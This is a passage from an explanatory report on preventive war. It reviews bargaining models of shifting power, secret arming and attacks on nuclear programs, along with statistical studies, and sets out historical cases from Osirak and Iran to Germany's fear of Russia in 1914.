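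In this example, the condition for a shift of several years already holds in the first year, which means that peace will not last through the shift. When war comes depends on the path in between. On the twelve-year path in the table, if growth is slightly faster than the minimum, B attacks at once, because it would lose more with each year of waiting than the whole yield A could give it in return.

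A declining state may therefore tolerate the early part of a rival's rise and still go to war to prevent the rest. Several years of peace are weak evidence that the two sides have solved their commitment problem. The largest part of the shift may not have arrived yet, and the rising state may be making concessions to persuade its rival to delay an attack.

### From the model to real cases

Both conditions are sufficient for war within the model, but war can also occur without them, even between governments that know everything about each other. In Fearon's example, p rises only to 0.7, short of the 0.87 that Powell's condition would require, but B still attacks because it expects to get less than the best possible peace would give it.

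A shift above the threshold does not guarantee war in practice. Powell cautions that a model that meets his condition explains a real conflict only if it represents that conflict well. In a real conflict, the two states may be able to trade or limit power, or another state may intervene. Powell also treats the shift as given and leaves its causes for later work.

The best statistical support for the mechanism comes from American state politics. In his later chapter, Powell cites work by Rui de Figueiredo on the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending. De Figueiredo found evidence that a party gives the governor this power to protect its policies when it controls the legislature but expects to lose it, and usually holds the governorship. He and Richard Vanden Bergh also found that Democrats who expected their control to be temporary were more likely to pass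 laws that make it harder for agencies to change policy.

Powell considers this evidence of limited use where institutions are weak. In a legislature, a few seats can decide who has the majority, and the rules give the majority great advantages, so power can shift a long way overnight. No comparable rule turns a small change in wealth or weapons into control over another state. Powell calls the empirical importance of shifting power an open question.

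The condition is also hard to test on a particular war, because nobody observes p or d directly. A historian can count soldiers, steel production or ships, but has to judge how far a change in them would have altered the outcome of a war that may never have happened. The estimate of d matters just as much. If war would destroy 10 percent of what is at stake, patient states will fight over a rise in p of just over 0.11. If it would destroy 30 percent, the rise must exceed about 0.43. An expected rise of 0.25 is more than twice the first threshold but well below the second, so two advisers who agree about the rival's growth could still disagree about whether the model predicts war.

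## When the shift is a choice that rivals may not see

Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts result from a government's choice to build up its forces. A rival that sees the decision in time may be able to deter the buildup by threatening to attack. If so, a shift of this kind should lead to war only when the rival cannot be sure whether it is under way.

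### Chosen and unchosen shifts

A shift in power is exogenous if no state chooses it, as when one economy grows faster than another, and endogenous if a state does choose it, as when it builds a new weapon.

Kocher illustrates the difference in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. Japan and West Germany gained on the American economy in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military or a nuclear weapon, and the United States never saw them as threats. Iran has not been gaining on the United States economically, but a nuclear weapon would make it secure from an American invasion for the first time.

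The models measure a shift in power by the change in p, the chance of winning a war, so a fast military buildup is not always a large shift. A 10 percent rise in military spending may barely change p, while a first nuclear weapon may change it a great deal and hardly show in the spending figures. Chosen and unchosen shifts also overlap, because economic growth pays for arms.

### The decision to arm

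Debs and Monteiro study a game between state A, which may arm, and state B, which may attack to stop it. In each of two periods, they divide something worth 1. First, A decides whether to invest in new arms. B may then detect an investment or miss it, so if B sees nothing, it can't be sure that A hasn't invested. Next, B either attacks or offers A a share. The arms are ready only in the second period, and an attack in the first period stops the program.

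Suppose that p is 0.25 if A is unarmed and 0.75 if it has the new arms, that war destroys a fifth of one period's value, and, for simplicity, that both periods count equally. A can then expect 0.2 from fighting unarmed and 0.6 from fighting with the new arms. B makes the offers and gives A exactly these amounts, so successful arming moves 0.4 from B to A in the second period. B would lose 0.2 by attacking in the first period, because it would expect 0.6 from war instead of the 0.8 it keeps in peace. After a war, bargaining resumes in the second period with A still unarmed, whereas in Fearon's model the winner takes everything forever.

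If B always sees an investment, there is no war. B would attack as soon as A invested, because giving up 0.2 now saves it 0.4 later. A would then have paid for arms it never got, so it does not invest. If the new arms would raise p only to 0.45, they would move just 0.16 from B to A. That is less than the 0.2 B would lose by attacking, so B lets A arm. The threat of war therefore deters A only from investments that would raise p by more than 0.25, which is again Powell's d/(1 − d).

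This result depends on the delay between investing in arms and being able to use them, which gives B time to strike. Kocher applies the result to a Chinese navy able to project power around the world. Such a fleet would be easy to see and would take decades to become usable, so he expects the United States to be able to deter China from building one.

### Arming in secret

Now suppose that B has only an even chance of detecting an investment, and that investing costs A 0.1. If B attacked only when it detected an investment, A would invest, because an even chance of gaining 0.4 is worth 0.2 on average, which is more than the cost. But if A always invested, B would always attack, and A would gain nothing from investing.

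In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. A arms with a probability of two-thirds. When B sees no sign of arming, it puts the chance that A is arming at one-half, so its expected loss from waiting is 0.2, the same as its loss from attacking. In that case, B attacks half the time. Overall, war breaks out with a probability of two-thirds. A quarter of those wars are what Debs and Monteiro call mistaken, because A was not arming.

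| Chance that B detects an investment | Chance that A arms | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 25 percent | 57 percent | 71 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent | 25 percent |
| 70 percent | 77 percent | 62 percent | 6 percent |
| 75 percent or more | 0 | 0 | none |

Peace can hold even if B might fail to detect an investment by A. Once B has a 75 percent chance of detecting it, A's chance of getting away with it is too small to justify the cost. B needs better detection when arms cost less. If investing cost A only 0.02, B would need a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

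Below that level, better detection reduces the chance of war surprisingly little, from 75 percent to about 60 percent. Once detection reaches that level, the chance drops at once to zero. A becomes more likely to arm as detection improves, because B is more reassured when it sees nothing, and A can exploit this. The exact percentages depend on the numbers chosen here, but Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better information makes war less likely and lowers the share of wars that are mistaken.

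### Why effective wars are more often mistaken

In a longer version of the game, the two states bargain year after year. Debs and Monteiro define the effectiveness of a preventive war as the number of years it keeps A from arming. The more effective preventive wars are, the larger the share of them that are fought against a state that is not arming.

For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and the new arms permanently raise p from 0.25 to 0.40 for a single payment of 0.4. War again destroys a fifth of one year's value, and B again has an even chance of detecting an investment. If A could try again the year after a war, B would not attack, and A would arm in peace. If a war held A back for two years, A would arm with 30 percent probability in any year when it could, and about half of B's wars would be mistaken. If a war held A back for ten years, that probability would be only 7 percent, and about 85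 percent of the wars would be mistaken.

A more effective war keeps B safe for longer with the same losses, so B is willing to attack on weaker suspicion. A therefore arms less often, but B cannot see when A has held back. In both cases, B attacks about a quarter of the time when it has seen no sign of arming, because a lower rate would tempt A to arm every time. Since A arms less often and B still attacks without proof at the same rate, most of the wars occur when A has not armed. B knows how often it will be wrong and still does no worse by attacking than by waiting.

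### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November after four years away. By early March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its program. The United States invaded later that month. American investigators then concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

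Several features of the case fit the model. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier program from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, so a lack of evidence in 2003 was only mildly reassuring. American leaders also expected a quick victory, which would limit the war's damage, and a new Iraqi government that would not restart the program. In the two-period example, where war destroys 20 percent of the value, B needs to be 50 percent sure that A is arming before an attack makes sense. If war destroyed only 5 percent, about 11 percent would be enough.

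Debs and Monteiro discussed the causes of the war on the blog *The Duck of Minerva*, and the political scientist David Lake replied that there had been no uncertainty. He wrote that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. This is a serious objection because, in the model, B knows that it may be wrong. If American officials were sure of something false, the explanation has to include how they came to believe it.

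Some of them relied on what they took for positive evidence, such as aluminum tubes they thought were meant for enriching uranium. The model has no such false alarms, since B sees proof only if A is arming. Adding them would make the model more realistic without changing its main point, that an unarmed state can be attacked because it cannot show that it is unarmed.

Readers of Kocher's essay raised the opposite objection. They cited a former CIA official who said the White House had heard in 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and they pointed to officials who had wanted to attack Iraq since the late 1990s. If those officials would have gone to war whatever the inspectors found, doubts about the program helped them justify the war but did not cause it. Alternatively, they may have heard the report and distrusted its source.

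The model also leaves out Saddam Hussein's reason for not doing more to prove that he had disarmed. The American investigators concluded that he wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have weapons of mass destruction. A two-player game cannot represent a state that would have to look weak to one enemy to reassure another. Iraq is a clear case of a war against a state that was not building the weapon its attacker feared, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker reasoned as B does.

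### Trading arms for peace

In Chadefaux's model, states avoid war by trading power itself, and they can always see how much each side holds. But if A has a secret program, B cannot tell whether A has given up any power.

Monitoring can help, as Chadefaux illustrates with the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951. Arms control had failed to stop German rearmament in the 1930s, so the founders chose to supervise coal and steel, the industries that any large rearmament would need. A joint High Authority could monitor production and fine those who broke the rules. It could not force a government to obey, but a lasting violation would have given the other members early warning of rearmament. The founders also wanted the economic benefits of a common market.

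B could instead pay A each year not to arm. In Debs and Monteiro's longer game, this can fail because the payments make war more attractive to B, which could keep A disarmed for a time by fighting instead of paying. Greater patience does not always help, because a more patient A gives more weight to what it could gain by arming secretly and so asks for larger payments.

Chadefaux found that bargaining can also fail when the two sides trade something that is both valuable in itself and a source of power, such as territory. To reassure B, A may have to give up a lot now and wait for its own growth to make up the loss. If A cares much less about the future than B does, it will refuse, and war can follow even though neither side hides anything. Fearon's model of strategic territory avoids this problem because it assumes both states are equally patient.

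### Watching a weapons program

A government often knows that its rival has a weapons program but not how close it is to success. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model this situation. B already has a new weapon, and A has a chance λ of acquiring it in any given year. If A succeeds, p rises by Δ. War settles the dispute for good but costs the two sides a total of c every year from then on, of which B bears c<sub>B</sub>. In this report's notation, B attacks if

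δλ(Δ − c)/(1 − δ) > p + c<sub>B</sub>.

The left side is B's expected loss from waiting another year. The right side is what B gives up this year by fighting, compared with receiving the whole yield, which A could offer for peace. So even a large shift does not cause war if it is unlikely to come soon. With δ at 0.9, a rise in p from 0.25 to 0.75, and a yearly cost of 0.1 to each side, B attacks only if A's chance of success within the year is above about 13 percent.

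A program usually comes closer to success as it goes on. Suppose that A's chance of getting the weapon is 2 percent in the first year and rises by three percentage points a year. B does best to wait and attack in the fifth year, when the chance reaches 14 percent, but by then there is about a 24 percent chance that A already has the weapon. Bas and Coe use this reasoning to explain why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949. American leaders expected the Soviet program to take much longer than it did. Other accounts put more weight on America's lack of readiness for war or on moral objections.

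A therefore has a reason to hide its progress even if everyone knows about its program. If B could follow every step, it would wait until A was certain to succeed within the year, when B's reason to attack would be strongest. If B can only guess, it may never find the danger urgent enough to attack, or it may act too late. A cannot reassure B by reporting slow progress, because it would report the same thing if progress were fast. Inspections could make such a report believable.

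Bas and Coe also qualify Fearon's conclusion that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later. In Fearon's model, power shifts in only one direction. If either side may get the new weapon first, each must consider that the winner might then attack to keep its monopoly. That makes war more attractive before either has the weapon. Bas and Coe think such fears played a part in the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt, which began before either had a deliverable nuclear weapon, though they acknowledge that this reading is controversial.

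In this model, A does not choose whether to pursue the weapon. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe add that choice and let B observe A's efforts and progress only imperfectly. B again waits until success seems imminent, and depending on chance, the result is a surprise weapon, a crisis or a mistaken war. They find that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most real encounters between a state seeking nuclear weapons and a potential attacker. They also find that better monitoring may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. The table above shows a similar effect in a simpler game.

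### Estimating and learning

Uncertainty about future power can also prevent war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that do not know how power will shift and have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. A sudden gain by one side may be temporary, and a rival that allows for this has less reason to attack than one that is sure the gain will last.

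Uncertainty can therefore cause or prevent war, depending on what B is unsure about. If B cannot tell whether A is arming, the result can be a war that would not have happened under full visibility, because A would have held back. But doubt about how far a shift will go can prevent a war that certainty would have caused.

Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba's *Information, Commitment, and War* (2011) combines private information with a shift in power in a model of what happens once fighting starts. In models with private information alone, fighting helps end a war because the two sides learn from each battle how strong they are, which brings their demands closer together. When power is also shifting, what they learn can prolong the war.

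Suppose that in Fearon's example, B does not know whether A's chance of winning will later be 0.45 or 0.7. B could accept a deal with the weaker A but not with the stronger one. If B concludes from the fighting that it faces the stronger A, it has less reason to settle than it had at the start. Wolford and colleagues find that such a war can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer it lasts. A state's war aims can also grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong.

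### War over a shift that everyone can see

Kocher concludes that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. Debs and Monteiro's result is narrower, since it covers only shifts that a state can choose not to make. One reply comes from Krainin's model of slow shifts, in which growth that is modest each year but continues for decades can cause war even when both governments foresee all of it. B cannot deter this growth as it would deter a weapons program, because A has made no decision that A could reverse.

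The reply is strongest where growth alone changes the odds of winning. Usually a government must first turn its new wealth into forces, which Japan and West Germany chose not to do in the 1980s. A rival can watch for that step and threaten to attack if it happens. In response, A might arm gradually, so that no single year's increase is worth a war. B would often accept this, as with land in Fearon's model of territory, unless one step caused a sudden jump in A's chance of winning.

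## What the historical record shows

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed in 1954 that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not a war of conquest. But his claim cannot show how often a shift in power leads to war, because he did not count the times when a great power fell behind a rival and kept the peace.

A preventive motive is also easy to find once a war has begun. Levy points out that a government bent on conquest may call its attack preventive to win support at home and abroad. Sometimes both sides have the motive. In 1870 France feared the rise of Prussia, while Prussia may have worried about French army reforms. Lists of more recent cases share Taylor's problem. *Putin's Preventive War*, for example, finds preventive logic in China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but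 in all of these cases a state did attack.

### Measuring what leaders expect

A better test compares pairs of states that fought with pairs that did not. It also needs a measure of what leaders expected, because the theory is about future power. Past changes in power are a poor substitute, since leaders may fear a shift that has not yet begun. Later changes are also a poor substitute, since a successful preventive war stops the shift that leaders feared.

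Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, made the first general statistical attempt to test whether the preventive motive makes war more likely. He found that the motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war, as one would expect if states often fall behind their rivals but rarely fight over it.

Levy objects that studies of this kind measure power with a single combined index. The usual data cover soldiers, military spending, population and industrial output. They capture gradual change fairly well but miss sudden jumps, such as the one produced by Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955. Lemke's result is therefore stronger evidence about slow growth than about sudden jumps.

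Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expectations directly. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and used the forecasts to estimate its future chance of winning a war against a given rival. When a state's estimated chance rose, the rival became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory, and the measure is closer than Lemke's to what the theory describes. But the researchers' forecasts may differ from what governments believed at the time. Forecasts based on past trends would also probably miss a secret weapon or a technical breakthrough.

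*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) returned to Lemke's data on major powers from 1816 to 1992 and added the interest rates governments paid on their debt. Higher rates were associated with a greater likelihood of war. Expensive borrowing makes war harder to fund, which should make war less likely, but it also makes it harder for a rising state to buy off its rival all at once. The result fits Powell's argument that borrowing can help keep the peace.

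Experiments avoid the problem of measuring expectations because the players know exactly how power will shift. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023), in *Preventive wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the odds moved toward the rising side between the stages. The declining side fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could bind itself to a later offer, as Fearon's model predicts. Letting the players communicate also reduced fighting, although nonbinding promises have no effect in the model. People seem to trust each other somewhat more than the theory predicts, at least when the stakes are small.

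### Longer and deadlier wars

A state that fights to stop a rival's rise needs a victory large enough to keep the rival down, and winning a province will not achieve that. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) reasons that this should make such wars unusually hard to settle, and tests the claim on 103 wars between states since the Napoleonic era.

He measures how far the balance of power moved in the ten years before each war. If one side went from twice as strong as the other to equal, it lost half its relative strength, and the war scores 0.5. The median war scores 0.24. The table compares the wars his model predicts after a small shift (the tenth percentile) and a large one (the ninetieth), with other conditions held at typical values.

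| | After a small shift | After a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | under 2 months | about 6 months |
| Wars lasting more than a year | about 6 percent | more than a third |
| Wars killing more than 100,000 soldiers | well under 1 percent | about 10 percent |

Two further results suggest that the commitment problem is the reason. Wars that followed large shifts took much longer to end in a settlement, but conquests came sooner. This is consistent with declining states refusing compromise and gambling on a decisive victory. Heavier fighting brought an earlier settlement in wars that followed small shifts, as it should if the two sides are learning how strong they are, but it did not do so in wars that followed large shifts.

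Weisiger also describes how a preventive war can create a second commitment problem. The victim had no plans to attack, so it does not believe the attacker's claim of self-defense. It concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement, and it may then refuse to accept anything less than the attacker's unconditional surrender.

Because the measure is based only on past shifts in power, it can miss fear of future ones. Britain fought Russia in the Crimean War partly for fear that Russia would take Constantinople, but that had not happened, so the war gets a low score. Vietnam's war with Cambodia scores high, although there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The effect on length and deaths holds up across many versions of the analysis, but it is not statistically significant when Weisiger leaves out all the control variables, such as terrain.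 The data include only wars, so they can show what happens after a preventive war starts but not how often a shift in power leads to one.

### The declining state's war plan

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, chose cases in which relative power shifted, whether or not war followed. He found twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the weaker state's economy grew or shrank by at least 20 percent relative to the stronger one's over about a decade. He kept only pairs in which the declining state's military planners saw the other as their main enemy in a region.

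War broke out in ten of the twelve cases. Lee argues that the declining state's military strategy decides the outcome. An attrition strategy wears down the enemy's main forces in head-on battles. A maneuver strategy gets around or through them to cut off their supplies and communications, as Germany did to France in 1940.

| Declining state's strategy | Cases | It started a war | The rising state started a war | No war |
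|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maneuver | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Lee presents this as a rival to other theories of power shifts, but it fits the bargaining models well. A maneuver strategy offers a quick victory, which lowers the expected losses from war. It also makes the expected shift larger, because a growing rival can use its new forces to close the gaps that the plan relies on. And it depends on surprise, so the declining state can't reveal its strength to get better terms, a problem Japan had in 1904.

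Lee's theory correctly predicts both whether war occurs and who starts it in seven of the twelve cases. The best of the three theories he compares it with predicts both in four. The main objection is that a government that has decided to attack will look for a plan that promises a quick victory, so the plan may result from the decision. Lee's reply is fair but rests on one case. He argues that states cannot have such a plan just by wanting one, and points out that Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914 with an attrition strategy.

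The ten wars are also not independent tests, because eight of them belong to the two world wars. In Lee's data, Germany in 1914 was declining relative to Russia but rising relative to France and Britain, so a single German decision counts once for the preventive theory and twice against it. Germany's wars against Britain and France in 1939 are the other two that a rising state started. They are harder to reconcile with Fearon's model, in which the rising state never attacks because it can get more by waiting.

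### Declining states that did not attack

Lee's two peaceful cases are Russia's decline relative to Germany from 1870 to 1890 and Britain's relative to the United States from 1860 to 1914. The shift between Britain and the United States was one of the largest in modern history, and Britain made concessions as American power grew. In 1896 it agreed under American pressure to arbitrate a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a future canal across Central America.

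These are the kind of concessions that a declining state in Fearon's model fights to avoid. Britain could accept them partly because the shift took decades, so no single year's loss was worth a war. War would also have been dangerous, because Canada was exposed to invasion and Britain had rivals closer to home. By Lee's account, Britain never had a plan for winning quickly. British leaders may also have expected Americans to use their power in ways Britain could accept. The case fits the bargaining theory and several other theories equally well.

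Britain and France did not attack Germany in the mid-1930s, even though it was rearming quickly and they were still stronger. Levy, drawing on his work with Norrin Ripsman, attributes British policy mainly to the government's expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary and that Britain would be in a better position once its own rearmament caught up. A state that expects this should buy time, and Ripsman and Levy interpret appeasement as an attempt to do so. The case would look like a failure of the theory if judged only by the growth of German forces.

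The two governments had other reasons to hold back. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, British leaders doubted that force would solve their problem. According to the political scientist Scott Silverstone, they feared that even a successful war would divide the British public and create a European order that few would accept as legitimate.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

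Nuclear weapons programs are the closest precedent for a technology that a rival might attack before it is ready. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Three conditions made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country with the program, and conflicting foreign policy interests. Fox and colleagues later reran the analysis with the same data and code and got the same estimate for earlier conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

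Most attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars that had begun for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked the heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Up to 2012, the only peacetime strikes were two Israeli raids, one on Iraq and one on Syria.

Governments considered many more attacks than they carried out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how the Kennedy administration discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's program. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and then called it off. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s, and in 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea before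 the two governments reached a deal.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states, but individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann reports that the likely military consequences helped dissuade American officials from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. The difference may come partly from how Fuhrmann and Kreps treated attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. These dangers may do little to stop a frightened government from planning an attack, but still stop it from carrying it out.

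### Osirak

Israel's 1981 raid destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and international inspectors monitored it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs.

There is good evidence that the raid closed off one route to a bomb. Iraq lost its reactor, and France refused to help the Iraqi nuclear program afterward. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* studied such attacks more generally and found that some delayed the target's program.

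Iraq's response to the raid is the main argument on the other side. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded that Iraq had no firm weapons program before the raid and started a secret one because of it. The new program had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, but it had far more money and political support. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and foreign governments did not know where many of the facilities were. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns more generally that an attack can drive a program underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

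Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor probably slowed Iraq's technical progress at first and strengthened its determination to get a bomb. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have gone with the reactor intact, but the program continued until the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended it.

### Iran

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) judged an Israeli or American attack less likely than press coverage implied. One reason was that neither country had fought a war with Iran. Another was that an attack was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the experts to rebuild.

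The first reason weakened in 2024, when Israel and Iran attacked each other's territory directly for the first time. On June 13, 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on June 22, and a ceasefire took hold two days later. Israel called its attack preemptive, but it was mainly preventive in the sense used here, because the danger Israel cited was a future Iranian bomb. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one.

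The doubts about effectiveness proved more accurate. An early American intelligence assessment was that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the level used in weapons. Afterward, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

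On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Fuhrmann had listed a closure of the strait among the possible harmful consequences of an attack. A ceasefire followed in April.

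The attackers had aims besides stopping a bomb, including weakening Iran's missile forces and government. Still, the sequence supports Levy's point that a limited strike is worth little if the target can rebuild within a few years. The attacker then has to accept the program, negotiate, or keep fighting. The raids on Iraq and Syria had suggested that a state could destroy a nuclear program from the air without starting a war, but each of those programs depended on a single reactor.

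### How often large shifts end in war

No study gives a reliable rate at which declining states start wars. In Lee's sample, the declining state started a war in six of twelve cases. That rate is probably too high for great powers in general, because he chose pairs that were already hostile and followed some of them for decades. The cases also come from a world without nuclear weapons.

The rate of preventive attack is much lower for states approaching the nuclear threshold. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and no rival attacked any of them in peacetime to stop them from building their first, although American officials debated striking the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. Among states that seemed to be trying to build nuclear weapons, only Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked. Iraq was also invaded in 2003, when it no longer had a program. The ten don't include any state that gave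 up its program because it feared an attack, so the threat of force may have mattered more often than its use.

Each target of these attacks was far weaker than its attacker and had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The expected shift in power from the Soviet and Chinese programs was much larger, but the United States still let it happen.

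## Germany's fear of Russian power in July 1914

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb student shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austro-Hungarian leaders blamed Serbia, and on July 5 and 6 Germany promised to back them against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on July 23 and declared war five days later. Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30. By August 4, Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

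German leaders may have taken such a risk over a Balkan quarrel because they expected Russia to become too strong to fight within about three years. Several of them wrote or spoke about this coming shift, so historians can compare their reasoning with the models in some detail.

### The Russian program and the German plan

Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 left the Russian army hardly able to fight a European war, but the army recovered quickly. A few weeks before war broke out in 1914, Russia adopted the Great Program, which was to add about 480,000 men to the peacetime army by 1917, an increase of more than a third. France helped finance the railways that would carry these troops west. It let Russia borrow up to 500 million francs a year for five years, provided Russia enlarged its army and built the lines the two general staffs wanted.

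| | 1914 | Planned for 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian peacetime army | about 1.4 million | about 1.9 million |
| Trains a day to the western frontier | 360 | 560 |
| Time needed to deploy the main forces | about 30 days | 18 days |

The figures for trains and for deployment in 1917 come from the historian Norman Stone's *The Eastern Front* (1975). Stone estimates that by 1917 Russia would have been only about three days slower to deploy than Germany.

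Those days mattered because Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its war plan went back to Alfred von Schlieffen, who led the General Staff until the end of 1905. Seven of Germany's eight armies would go west, pass through Belgium around the French defenses, and defeat France in about six weeks. The eighth army and the Austro-Hungarians would hold off Russia until the others could return by rail. If Russia could deploy in 18 days, it might invade eastern Germany in force while most of the German army was still in France. Few deny that Germany meant to attack France first, though the historian Terence Zuber disputes that a fixed "Schlieffen Plan" ever existed.

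German planners also thought they had to win quickly. The historian Hans Delbrück had argued that Frederick the Great wore his enemies down by avoiding battle, but that method lengthened the war and ruined Prussia's economy. According to The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014), Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined its enemies.

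Lee uses the Schlieffen Plan as an example of a maneuver strategy. The plan depended on a gap of a few weeks before Russian forces deployed, which faster deployment could close. Levy adds that German generals were confident they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a war on two fronts.

Germany's leaders had no ready plan to fight Russia alone, however. On August 1, after a misleading telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, told him this was impossible. The General Staff had stopped updating its plan for a main attack on Russia in 1913.

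### The evidence of preventive thinking

The best-known early evidence comes from December 8, 1912, when the Kaiser met his senior military and naval advisers during a war in the Balkans. He had just learned that Britain would probably not let Germany crush France. Admiral Georg von Müller, who was present, wrote in his diary that Moltke considered war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the navy, wanted to wait 18 months, until the navy had finished widening the Kiel Canal for its largest ships and building a submarine harbor at Heligoland. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready then either, while the army's position would get steadily worse.

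That meeting took place eighteen months before June 1914, so some historians, notably Fritz Fischer and John Röhl, interpret it as a decision to postpone war until then. But Müller wrote that the result was practically nil, and complained that Moltke did not follow through on his argument and propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg did not attend. The diary is good evidence of what Moltke wanted in 1912, but weak evidence that the government had a timetable for war.

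In the spring of 1914, Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, and that he did not know how Germany would cope with its enemies after that. He thought Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a fair chance, and that Jagow should direct foreign policy toward an early war. Jagow refused. This is the most explicit proposal for a preventive war in the German record, but it comes from Jagow's own later recollection, which may be self-serving. The account fits what others heard from Moltke. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, recalled that Moltke told him in May 1914 that any delay would reduce their chances.

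Historians rely heavily on the diary of Bethmann Hollweg's assistant, Kurt Riezler, for evidence of Bethmann Hollweg's thinking. On July 7, Riezler recorded him describing Russia's growing power as a nightmare that weighed more and more heavily on Germany. According to the next day's entry, he thought Germany had some prospect of winning if war came over Austria-Hungary's quarrel, and might break up the alliance against it if Russia backed down.

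Karl Dietrich Erdmann published Riezler's diary in 1972. In 1983 another historian, Bernd Sösemann, pointed out that the entries for July and August 1914 are on loose sheets, while the later ones are in notebooks. Riezler may therefore have rewritten the loose entries after the event. Erdmann defended the diary, and most historians still use it, though they are more careful about its exact wording. Bethmann Hollweg, who by 1918 had lost office and had good reason to blame the generals, reportedly admitted that year that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", because the generals had said that Germany could still avoid defeat now but not in two years.

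A letter Jagow wrote during the crisis, on July 18, to Karl Max von Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, survives in the German government's files. Jagow wrote that Russia was not yet ready for war, but that in a few years it would be, and would then overwhelm Germany with its numbers, its Baltic fleet and its strategic railways, while Germany's own side grew weaker. He said he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came. Lichnowsky opposed the government's policy, so Jagow was probably choosing arguments to persuade him. Even so, the letter shows that the foreign secretary who had turned Moltke down in the spring was using much of Moltke's reasoning by July.

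### What Russia could not promise

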